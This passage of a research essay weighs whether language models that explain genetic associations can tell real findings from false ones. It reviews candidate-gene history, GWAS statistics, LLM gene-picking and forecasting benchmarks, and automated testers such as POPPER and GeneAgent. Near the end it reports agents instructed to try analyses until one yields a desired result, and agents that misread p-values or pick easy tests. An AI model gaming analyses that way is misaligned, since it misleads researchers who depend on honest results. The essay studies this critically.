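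The evidence on chronic fatigue syndrome is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Dibble, McGrath and Ponting (2020), in *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS*, looked up variants from 11 earlier studies in the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people, of whom 1,829 said a doctor had diagnosed them with the condition. The variants' p-values in the new data were spread between 0 and 1, as they would be for variants picked at random, rather than bunched near zero, as expected if the earlier findings were real. One of the earlier studies had compared 40 patients with 42 other people and reported associations with four variants in NR3C1, the gene for the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol. In the UK Biobank, those four variants had p-values between 0.71 and 0.97.

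Nobody knows how many of the 1,829 people would meet a strict definition of the illness, and even 1,829 is a small sample for finding weak effects. Five groups had searched the whole genome in the same data and did not agree on a single variant. One group found a variant near the gene SLC25A15, but only among women. Dibble and colleagues called all these results preliminary, but they worked out a mechanism for this one. The gene's protein carries the amino acid ornithine into mitochondria, so a less active gene should leave more ornithine in the blood. Two studies of patients gave this some support and a third did not. The mechanism may be right, but Dibble and colleagues proposed it before anyone knew whether the association was real.

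Better knowledge of the biology has not obviously solved the problem. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Wong, Arathimos and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 variants in a brain signalling system that affects anxiety-like and depression-like behaviour in rodents. The researchers used software to choose most of the variants for their likely effect on gene function. In samples of 85,881 to 386,769 people, none of the 15 was associated with depression, anxiety or metabolic problems. Three variants from an earlier genome-wide study, included as a check, did show their expected associations with depression.

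Some researchers still study candidate genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews studies in which a single variant supposedly changes how exercise affects depression. It describes many of these interactions as biologically plausible, but says one common variant is statistically unlikely to have a large, reliable effect of this kind.

### Candidates that were right

Some genes chosen by mechanism were correct. In *Genetics of Cardiovascular Disease*, Vrablik, Dlouha and colleagues (2021) name APOE for cholesterol, APOA5 for triglycerides (another blood fat) and MC4R for body weight. They add that when genome-wide studies later found variants in known candidate genes, these often differed from the original variants and had stronger effects, so researchers sometimes had the right gene but not the best variant.

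The mechanisms for APOE and APOA5 are short. Both genes encode proteins that travel in the blood as part of the particles that carry fat, and the trait is the amount of fat in the blood. There are many more steps between the serotonin transporter and a diagnosis of depression, and the explanation could be wrong at any of them. This may be why plausibility was a better guide for blood fats than for psychiatric disorders. However, we can't calculate a success rate from three successes without knowing how many equally plausible candidates for blood fats failed.

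Researchers have often found it natural to give plausible genes an easier statistical test. *A Genome-Wide Investigation of SNPs and CNVs in Schizophrenia* (2009) did this for 25 candidate genes in 879 patients and 864 other people, correcting only for the number of variants tested within each gene. The best-known variant in COMT had a p-value of 0.94. One of the 45 variants tested in NOS1AP, another candidate, had a p-value of 0.033, which would look significant on its own. If the 45 variants were independent and none had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 78%.

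### A stricter threshold and replication

Genome-wide studies dropped the requirement for a mechanism and relied instead on the threshold of five in a hundred million, which comes from a simple calculation. If a study tests m variants that have no effect, and accepts any with a p-value below α, it will report mα false associations on average. Geneticists wanted this number to be no more than 0.05 for the whole study. A study may test several million variants, but neighbouring ones are not independent, and Sallis and colleagues give the usual approximation of one million independent tests. The threshold is therefore

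α = 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

With this threshold, the probability of at least one false association in the whole study is just under 5%, provided that chance is the only source of false associations.

The likelihood ratio of a significant result is the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its significance threshold, α. A small candidate gene study with 20% power and a threshold of 0.05 has a ratio of 4. A genome-wide study with only 10% power and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ has a ratio of 2 million. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (Liu, Papasian and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which 20 of 500,000 variants are real. In that example, the genome-wide result would have about a 99% chance of being real. For the candidate result to have even a 50% chance, the mechanism would have to supply evidence with a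 likelihood ratio of more than 6,000. Depression involves thousands of variants, so its base rate is higher than in this example, but their effects are also smaller and harder for a small study to detect.

Replication is the other safeguard. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculated how much it helps when several teams test the same association. If R is the odds that the association is real before anyone tests it, and B(p) is the chance that at least r of n studies succeed when each succeeds with probability p, then

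chance that the association is real = R × B(power) / [R × B(power) + B(α)]

Suppose ten studies test the same association, each with 20% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, and the prior odds that the association is real are 1 to 10. If we know only that at least one study found a significant result, the association has about an 18% chance of being real, because ten tests of a false association will produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. If at least three studies found one, the chance is 74%. But with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, at least three significant results raise the chance to only 0.3%. Replication at the 5% level is therefore not enough for a search through the whole genome, and geneticists use it together with the strict threshold.

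Liu and colleagues were sceptical of replication for other reasons. They imagined a trait with 20 real variants of equal effect and a study of 4,000 people. The study would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the variants, but only about a 10% chance of finding any particular one. A second study of the same size would have about a 49% chance of confirming a variant the first had found, even at a looser threshold of one in ten thousand, so a real association can easily fail to replicate.

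They also calculated that an association confirmed by three of four follow-up studies could still have only a 31% chance of being real. That figure is much too low for modern genome-wide studies, because it is based on a 5% significance threshold even for the initial search. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and their assumed power of 90%, the first result alone would have a better than 99% chance of being real. Neither calculation accounts for confounding, which can produce the same false association in a second study.

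### Functional stories for simulated genomes

In these cases, geneticists first had to find out which associations were false. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) avoided this step by simulating genomes without positive selection. Positive selection occurs when a variant spreads through a population because it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Researchers scan genomes for the traces it leaves, then look up what the genes in those places do. If the functions make sense, they tend to trust the scan more.

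Pavlidis and colleagues simulated 100 data sets without selection, each with 40 copies of the fruit fly's X chromosome. They based the population's history on flies in the Netherlands, whose ancestors had gone through a severe drop in numbers. Such a drop can leave traces similar to those of selection. They ran a widely used program that scans for signs of selection at 10,000 points along each simulated chromosome and kept the top 0.5%, so every scan produced hits, all of them false. They used the map of the real chromosome to list the genes at or near those points, on average 43 per data set. They then used standard software to check whether any biological category, such as cell adhesion, appeared in the list more often than expected.

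The software found significant categories in 77 of the 100 data sets. The average was about five per data set, and the maximum was 25. To see how much of this came from the software itself, the researchers also gave it random sets of 50 genes from the same chromosome.

| Source of the gene list | At least one significant category | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of 50 genes | 34% | 9% |
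| Simulated scan without selection | 77% | 64% |
| Same, with a different scanning method | 83% | 62% |
| Same, with both methods combined | 79% | 62% |

The scans did worse than random sets because their errors were not random. Genes with related functions often sit near each other on a chromosome, and false hits from the first method also cluster, so a single cluster can put several related genes on the list. The second method spreads its hits more evenly but favours long genes, a bias the software did not take into account. The false gene lists that researchers get from their own data may therefore look considerably more meaningful than the random lists used to test mechanism generators.

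Pavlidis and colleagues then searched the literature for reasons why selection might have favoured the three highest-scoring genes from the first simulated data set as flies spread from Africa to Europe, and found reasons for all three. Nobody knew the function of the first gene, but other researchers had found that light affects its activity and starvation reduces it, and daylight and habitat differ between the two continents. There was no direct evidence for the second, but its protein interacts with the proteins of two genes that earlier studies had reported as under selection. The third appeared to be involved in immune defence, which could plausibly come under selection in a new environment.

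Three stories are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The researchers were also trying to make a case, and they did not ask independent readers to compare these stories with stories about real selection. The 77% figure is based on more cases, but it measures only how often software finds a significant category, from which someone must still build a story. The researchers ran the same analysis on real flies from North Carolina and found nine significant categories, while 16 of the simulated data sets had more than ten. They concluded only that the categories could not show whether selection had acted on the real flies.

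Their explanation is that most genes do something important and that the literature is large enough to connect almost any gene to a broad theme such as adaptation to Europe. They recommend narrowing the question beforehand, for example by listing candidate genes from experimental evidence and then checking how often the scan identifies them. Unlike a story written after the scan, such a list can turn out to be wrong.

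### A real association with the wrong gene

Thresholds and replication test whether an association exists, but not whether its explanation is correct. For example, genome-wide studies found that variants in the gene FTO were associated with body weight and type 2 diabetes, and later studies quickly confirmed these associations. According to Vrablik and colleagues, the association with weight appeared in all major ethnic groups except black Africans, among whom it was much weaker.

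The FTO variants associated with body weight may act through a more distant gene, IRX3. The variants lie in a part of FTO that does not code for protein. Vrablik and colleagues cite evidence that this stretch of DNA makes contact with the control region of IRX3, and that the variants affect how active IRX3 is. In animals, IRX3 is also associated with body weight. It was natural to conclude that FTO itself affects weight, and its name now stands for "fat mass and obesity associated". That conclusion had a plausible mechanism, because the FTO protein changes chemical marks on DNA and RNA and could in principle affect the activity of many other genes.

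FTO may still have some role, as its protein has several other functions in the cell. But more association studies could not have shown that the variants act on IRX3, because each would have found the same variants in the same place. A language model choosing a gene at this locus may have learned from the early papers that named FTO.

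## The case that language models do tell real associations from false ones

When researchers picked candidate genes in the 1990s, they knew much less about what most genes do. A current language model has learned from decades of later papers, including studies of rare mutations and experiments in mice. On the optimistic view, this knowledge bears on which associations are real, so a model should find a good mechanism more often for a real association than for a false one.

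The argument works best for chance findings in a GWAS, which fall at roughly random places in the genome. Suppose the literature already links 100 of the roughly 19,000 human protein-coding genes to a trait, through evidence such as inherited disorders. A random stretch of DNA with ten genes would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of those 100. If half of the real loci include one, a model that produced convincing explanations for loci with such a gene and no others would have a hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a likelihood ratio of about 10.

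These invented numbers illustrate that the model must know the relevant genes and give a weaker answer when none of them is present. Researchers have much better evidence for the first ability than for the second.

### Picking the causal gene

Shringarpure and colleagues at the consumer genetics company 23andMe tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from 2024. They gave each model a trait and a list of genes, told it that it was an expert in biology and genetics, and asked it to identify the causal gene "based on literature evidence".

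The researchers needed loci where they already knew which gene was responsible. They took associations outside the protein-coding parts of genes and kept those within 500,000 DNA letters of a second association, in the same study, whose variant was in a coding part. They assumed that the gene containing the second variant was responsible for both associations, which is reasonable but does not replace a laboratory test of the gene.

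They assembled three sets of loci this way. The first, from earlier work by Weeks and colleagues, had 1,348 gene–trait pairs and was not available online. The second had 641 loci from the GWAS Catalog, a public database, all from papers published after April 2023. The third had 403 loci from 23 unpublished 23andMe studies.

The models were tested against two simpler methods. One picks the gene nearest to the variant. The other, the polygenic priority score (PoPS), favours genes with features that genes near the trait's associations across the genome tend to share. The table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of a method's answers that are right) and recall (the share of causal genes it finds) into one number between 0 and 1.

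| Loci | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| GWAS Catalog | 0.66 | 0.44 (nearest gene) |
| Weeks and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.50 (PoPS) |
| Unpublished 23andMe, all | 0.45 | 0.44 (PoPS), 0.41 (nearest gene) |
| Unpublished 23andMe, known loci only | 0.42 | 0.38 (PoPS) |
| Unpublished 23andMe, novel loci only | 0.48 | 0.52 (PoPS) |

Claude clearly led on the first two sets, though GPT-4o came close on the Weeks loci, with 0.58. Claude's lead almost disappeared on the unpublished data, and PoPS was ahead on the novel loci. Shringarpure and colleagues emphasise that Claude did no worse on novel loci than on known ones, which they take as a sign that it can generalise. But they called a locus novel when its main variant was not closely correlated with any variant in the GWAS Catalog, so papers on mice or rare diseases could still have connected the gene to the trait.

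Even so, Claude's tie with PoPS is impressive because Claude was given only the name of a trait and a list of gene names, while PoPS needs the full statistics from the study. Running Claude cost about a fifth of a cent per locus.

Some of this skill comes from matching themes. Shringarpure and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe each gene and each trait, converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the gene whose description was closest to the trait's. This method achieved 58% to 68% of Claude's performance. But a gene can match a trait's theme without affecting the trait, as happened with the serotonin transporter gene and depression.

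### Shuffled traits and missing genes

Two of their checks come closer to testing how the models handle false associations. In one, they paired each list of genes with a randomly chosen trait. Accuracy fell considerably, which they took as confirmation that the models were using the trait and not just picking prominent genes.

It does confirm that, but a model could fail this check and still give a convincing explanation every time. Suppose the list comes from a cholesterol locus and the shuffled trait is hair colour. If the model confidently names a pigment gene, or any gene other than the cholesterol one, its answer counts as wrong. Accuracy therefore falls whether or not the model detects that the locus is unrelated to hair colour. To find out whether it did, one would have to compare its confidence before and after the shuffle.

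In the other check, Shringarpure and colleagues did measure confidence. They removed the causal gene from each list, so every remaining answer was wrong, and the number of high-confidence answers fell by 77%. If the two runs covered the same loci, high-confidence answers were about 4.3 times as common when the causal gene was present (1 ÷ 0.23). Treated as a likelihood ratio, 4.3 would raise the chance that an association is real from 10% to about a third.

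That figure is the study's strongest support for the optimistic view, and it comes from models that had no option to decline. It is consistent with an earlier result from Hu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 declined to name a function for most random gene lists. But a list with its causal gene removed is only a rough imitation of a false association. It may be harder to recognise as false than a random locus, because neighbouring genes often have related functions and one of the remaining genes may look suitable. It is easier to recognise than the false associations of the candidate gene era, when the plausible gene was always on the list because researchers had started from it.

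The prompt also presupposed a causal gene, so even these checks did not test whether a model could tell if there was anything to explain. No one seems to have repeated the removal test with a 2026 model.

GPT-5.2, a newer model, shows more of the underlying knowledge. Baichoo and colleagues gave it only the trait and the gene names, in shuffled order, at 135 loci. It chose the accepted gene 86% of the time, compared with 79% when the prompt also included the evidence scores from their software. At another 114 loci, where the software had failed to find the accepted gene, GPT-5.2 picked it from the names 59% of the time.

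Recall of known genes can help a language model tell real associations from false ones. If a model recalls that mutations in a gene cause very high cholesterol, that is a reason to believe that a cholesterol association near the gene is real. Recall is a problem only when there is leakage, meaning that the model is recalling the paper that reported the association.

Other information in the prompt can also override the model's knowledge. When Baichoo and colleagues moved each gene's name to another gene's row of scores, accuracy at the 135 loci dropped to 28%. GPT-5.2 mostly chose whichever gene now had the top score, although it would usually have chosen the right one from the names alone.

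### Predicting the results of studies

Gene lists always come from one part of biology. A broader test is whether a model can tell a real research result from a false one written to look just as sensible. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built the BrainBench benchmark to test this. Neuroscientists took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each. They kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases", and altered anything else that would have given the change away.

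The human participants read both versions and chose the one they thought was real. The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues instead computed the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

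On 200 pairs, the models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers from the most expert fifth for each item raised the human score only slightly, to 66.2%. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and some had just seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

Luo and colleagues found no statistical sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model that they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, also beat the human experts. When the models saw only the sentences containing the changed result, they did much worse, so they were using the background and methods too. They were more often right when the gap in perplexity between the two versions of an abstract was larger.

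This is strong evidence that a model can absorb enough of a field to favour true results over false ones, but weaker evidence about explanations. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text running backwards also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that a model can do well on the task by picking up patterns of words, without anything like reasoning from cause to effect. Models tuned for conversation also did worse than their untuned versions, and nearly all mechanism generators use tuned models.

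Later tests have asked models to predict results directly. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, though a model may have read the well-known economics papers they came from. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects, even in studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, but it overestimated their size.

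The most convincing results come from 2026 models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main comparison for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 862 effects from 21 papers released after the model's training data ended. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. It would be hard to beat both rules by this much without being able to tell effective treatments from useless ones. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

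Average errors do not measure how often a model expects an effect where there is none. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in place of the human participants in dozens of published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but it also tended to produce significant results where the original studies had found none.

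### Choosing between versions and judging one

A user of a mechanism generator normally has one association and no altered version to compare it with. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested models with and without alternatives to compare, using questions about scientific advances. In one format, a model had to pick which of four approaches would succeed. In another, it read a single claim, either true or altered, and had to say whether a study would show this by a given date.

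GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On single claims it was right 49.1% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss and below the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. None of the five older models got above 53%.

One of their examples concerns drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptors. The true claim was that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a narrow finding seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. It answered yes to an altered claim that the drugs did not strengthen pain relief, which it considered more likely than not given the amount of research under way. (It also missed the multiple-choice question about this study.)

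The answer to a single-claim question depends on both whether the claim is true and whether anyone will publish it in time, so these questions probably understate the model's knowledge of biology. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance even on advances from before its training data ended, which also suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the questions. Still, the example shows why comparing two versions of a claim is easier. How plausible a claim sounds depends on more than its truth, including how specific it is and how much research exists on the subject. If two versions differ only in the result, most of these other factors are the same for both and cancel out, which can't happen when a model judges a claim alone.

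A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the plausibility score that a model gives a claim is

score = topic + truth + noise

where "topic" is the same for both versions of a claim, "truth" adds an amount d to the real version only, and "noise" varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If everything follows a normal distribution, the real version wins a matched comparison with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 81.4%, as on BrainBench, corresponds to a d of about 1.26.

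Now let the model score unrelated claims one at a time, with "topic" varying from claim to claim by a standard deviation of 3. The AUROC is then

Φ(d / √(2 × (1 + 3²)))

or about 0.61. With a cut-off halfway between the average real and average false score, the hit rate would be 58% and the false-alarm rate 42%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The value of 3 is invented, and a smaller one would do less damage. But the same model, with the same knowledge, can look excellent in one test and nearly useless in the other.

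*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had models pick the better of two research ideas. Without training on the task, models with eight billion parameters were right only 20% to 30% of the time once the scoring accounted for their tendency to favour one position in the prompt. After training on past outcomes, models of this size matched or beat GPT-5.

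Models can also succeed when judging one case at a time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. But Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the outcomes, and every model underestimated the large changes. The models were given the existing program, its score and usually the exact edit, much as Vivalt's were given a detailed study plan. That is far more information than a prompt with a trait and a few gene names contains.

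A model's weak judgement might also matter less if it reported low confidence when it was guessing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported.

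That is a bad sign for systems that rely on a written confidence score to flag null inputs, but the evidence is mixed. Vivalt's models gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in the gene study were about right at 0.9 and above, but too high between 0.6 and 0.8. The differences may come from the subject, the wording of the question or the age of the models, and no study has separated these explanations.

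Researchers could give a model each reported association along with its opposite and ask it to choose, but this would help only if one of the two were true. If a gene has no effect on asthma, it neither raises nor lowers the risk, and the model would just be picking the more plausible of two false claims.

Mechanism generators also differ from the models in these forecasting tests, which had to predict a result before seeing it. Someone who asks a generator why a gene raises the risk of asthma has already told it the result. The model can use everything it knows about the gene to support that result, even if it would have predicted no effect had it first been asked whether there was one.

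## The case for letting the model propose and a separate test decide

A generator that explains every association equally well could still be useful if something else separates the real ones from the false ones. On this view, the generator proposes a mechanism that suggests what to measure, and researchers use the measurement to decide whether the association is real.

Suppose one association in ten is real and the generator's stories have a likelihood ratio of 1. A convincing story leaves the chance that an association is real at 10%. Now suppose the story suggests an experiment that 80% of real associations would pass and only 5% of false ones. The experiment has a likelihood ratio of 16, so a pass raises the chance to 64%. The story is still useful to a laboratory that cannot test everything because it suggested the experiment, even though all the evidence came from the experiment itself.

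Geneticists made a similar change when they stopped relying on plausible mechanisms and adopted a strict statistical threshold. Tu and colleagues followed the same principle when they bred mice to check a gene that Med-PaLM 2 had picked. But breeding mice is slow, and a model can produce thousands of hypotheses in the meantime, so some researchers have tried to automate the test as well.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

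*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which language models design and run statistical tests. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot prove a hypothesis but can try to refute what it implies.

A user enters a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (IL-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal). This is too general to test directly, so a design agent derives a sub-hypothesis that data could contradict, along with a null hypothesis that there is no such effect. The agent has access to the names of the data tables and their columns, but not to the data. It revises its proposal, and a relevance checker (another language model call) discards the test if it has too little to do with the original hypothesis.

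An execution agent then writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running product that starts at 1. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will accept, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated (for an α of 0.1, the threshold is 10). Otherwise, the design agent uses the results so far to propose another test, up to a fixed limit.

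Huang and colleagues give this example for ZAP70:

| Round | Question | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | No result | – |
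| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The total passed 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER validated the hypothesis.

### Why the agent can stop whenever it likes

An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes it as the wealth of someone betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the bettor cannot expect to end up ahead. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

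POPPER uses the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The ZAP70 figures fit a κ of 0.5, which simplifies the formula to e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 1 then halves the total, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.0088 multiplies it by 5.3. (The final total is half of what rounds 1, 2 and 4 would produce by themselves, so the failed third round apparently halved it too.) If the null hypothesis is true and the test is exact, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e over that range is exactly 1.

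Suppose the hypothesis is false and the total so far is E. Whatever happened earlier, the next e-value averages at most 1, so the next total averages at most E. The total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, where no rule for when to quit produces a profit on average. The total therefore averages at most 1 when the agent stops, even if the agent stops as soon as the total exceeds 1.

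The last step is Markov's inequality. If a number is never negative and averages at most 1, it cannot be 10 or more in over 10% of cases, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general,

chance that a false hypothesis reaches 1/α ≤ α

Ordinary p-values do not allow this. An agent that ran up to five independent tests at the 10% level, and stopped at the first success, would validate 41% of false hypotheses (1 − 0.9⁵). *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that combining p-values in sequence typically requires special corrections. E-values are less sensitive, however. With κ at 0.5, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025, rather than 0.1, to reach the target of 10.

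### False positives and power on permuted data

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and set α at 10%. One group of hypotheses came from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. Two smaller groups concerned genes that, according to a genome-wide laboratory screen, regulate the immune signals IL-2 or interferon-gamma. The researchers created false hypotheses by randomly permuting the columns of the data tables.

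In the table, power corresponds to the hit rate and the false-positive rate to the false-alarm rate.

| Version | Published findings: false positives | Published findings: power | IL-2: false positives | IL-2: power | IL-2: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% | 7.1 |
| Same, without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% | 2.6 |
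| Same, with a standard way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| POPPER with OpenAI's o1 | 9.1% | 65.4% | 3.1% | 33.6% | 10.8 |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 84.4% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 1.1 |

For interferon-gamma, POPPER with Sonnet had a false positive rate of 8.5% and power of 59.1%. The 10.3% rate for published findings is slightly over the limit, but well within the variation between runs. Nine computational biologists who worked on some of the IL-2 hypotheses had similar accuracy but took almost ten times as long, though the comparison covered only 18 tasks.

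These likelihood ratios are much better than a sceptic would expect from stories alone. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and weaker model, used the same formula and validated real and false IL-2 hypotheses almost equally often. The formula therefore cannot correct for an agent that runs the wrong tests or misreads them. No one seems to have published these error rates for a 2026 model, which would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

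The base rate matters here too. A likelihood ratio of 7 raises a 10% chance to 44%, but it raises a 1% chance only to about 7%. Huang and colleagues point out that if someone gives POPPER only false hypotheses, every one it validates will be false. A user with 1,000 hypotheses could require a total of 10,000 for each, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 10%. A more lenient approach limits the expected share of validated hypotheses that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses this approach to search for faults in AI models, and contrasts it with POPPER's testing of one hypothesis at a time.

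### What the guarantee assumes

In this example, the guarantee holds only if every null hypothesis that POPPER tests would be true if ZAP70 did not regulate IL-2. Round 2 looks unlikely to meet this condition. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and also make IL-2, so tissues with many T cells could show high activity for both even if ZAP70 had no effect on IL-2. The small p-value would then be correct but would not support the hypothesis that ZAP70 regulates IL-2.

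This is confounding. Permuted data cannot reproduce it, so the false-positive rates above don't measure how often it leads POPPER to a wrong conclusion. The relevance checker is supposed to reject tests like the one in round 2, but it was somewhat lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while three of the researchers gave that rating to 77%.

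The guarantee also assumes that the agent's choice of each test does not depend on the result. Hiding the data from the design agent helps, but the theorem also requires the model's training to be independent of the data. Leakage is a risk because POPPER's tables include the GWAS Catalog, and a model trained on the paper behind one of the catalog's false associations could choose the test that reproduces it. Permuted tables would not reveal this problem either, because they are not in any model's training data.

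Finally, the p-values must be valid. Huang and colleagues reviewed 128 failures and found that misinterpreted p-values were the most common problem. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell. The result was highly significant, but it was not evidence that RAB39A regulates IL-2.

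### Checking the story against databases

Looking up a story's claims takes less work than testing them on data. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that looks up claims about gene sets. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, using the prompt from Hu and colleagues, first names the process the genes share and describes what they do. GeneAgent then splits this output into claims, looks up the genes in 18 databases, most of them compiled by experts, and labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. GPT-4 corrects the name, checks the rest of the text in the same way and writes a final version.

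GeneAgent uses databases because a language model that checks its own work may repeat its mistakes, which NIH (2025) called "circular reasoning". Across 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent checked nearly 16,000 claims and labelled 84% as supported and 8% as refuted. Two experts reviewed 132 of its decisions and judged 92% correct. The checks improved the gene set names modestly. For the 1,000 sets from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, average similarity to the accepted name rose from 0.689 to 0.705, where 1 is a perfect match.

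Looking up a gene in a database that records its real function can catch a false statement about it, such as GPT-4's incorrect account of WDTC1. But if a model described every gene in a random list accurately, its only false claim would be that the genes work together, and looking up each gene would not catch that.

GeneAgent does check that claim, mostly with software that looks for biological categories unusually common in the list. But software of this kind found significant categories in about a third of Pavlidis and colleagues' random gene sets, so this check would probably let some unrelated lists through. Wang and colleagues tested only real gene sets, so GeneAgent's false-alarm rate is unknown. For one set of 49 genes from mouse skin cancer cells, GeneAgent chose the name "cytosolic ribosome", which covered only 13 of them, and the experts found the result unsatisfactory. Wang and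 colleagues acknowledge in their preprint, *GeneAgent* (2024), that they did not try removing genes that don't fit with the rest.

Databases can also make the system too strict. Wang and colleagues found cases where GeneAgent rejected a correct name because the databases were incomplete. This is a particular problem for new mechanisms, which no database contains yet.

### Testers that share the proposer's mistakes

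Proposing and testing are less separate if the same model does both. In POPPER, one model designs the tests, rates their relevance and runs them. The data still determine the p-value, but a model that overrates the plausibility of a hypothesis may choose tests that are too easy to pass.

Using a different model as a reviewer helps to some extent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

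Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models that learned about serotonin and depression from the same papers could easily approve the same bad hypothesis.

### Searching until something passes

An agent can also try different analyses until one gives the desired result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include and what to adjust for.

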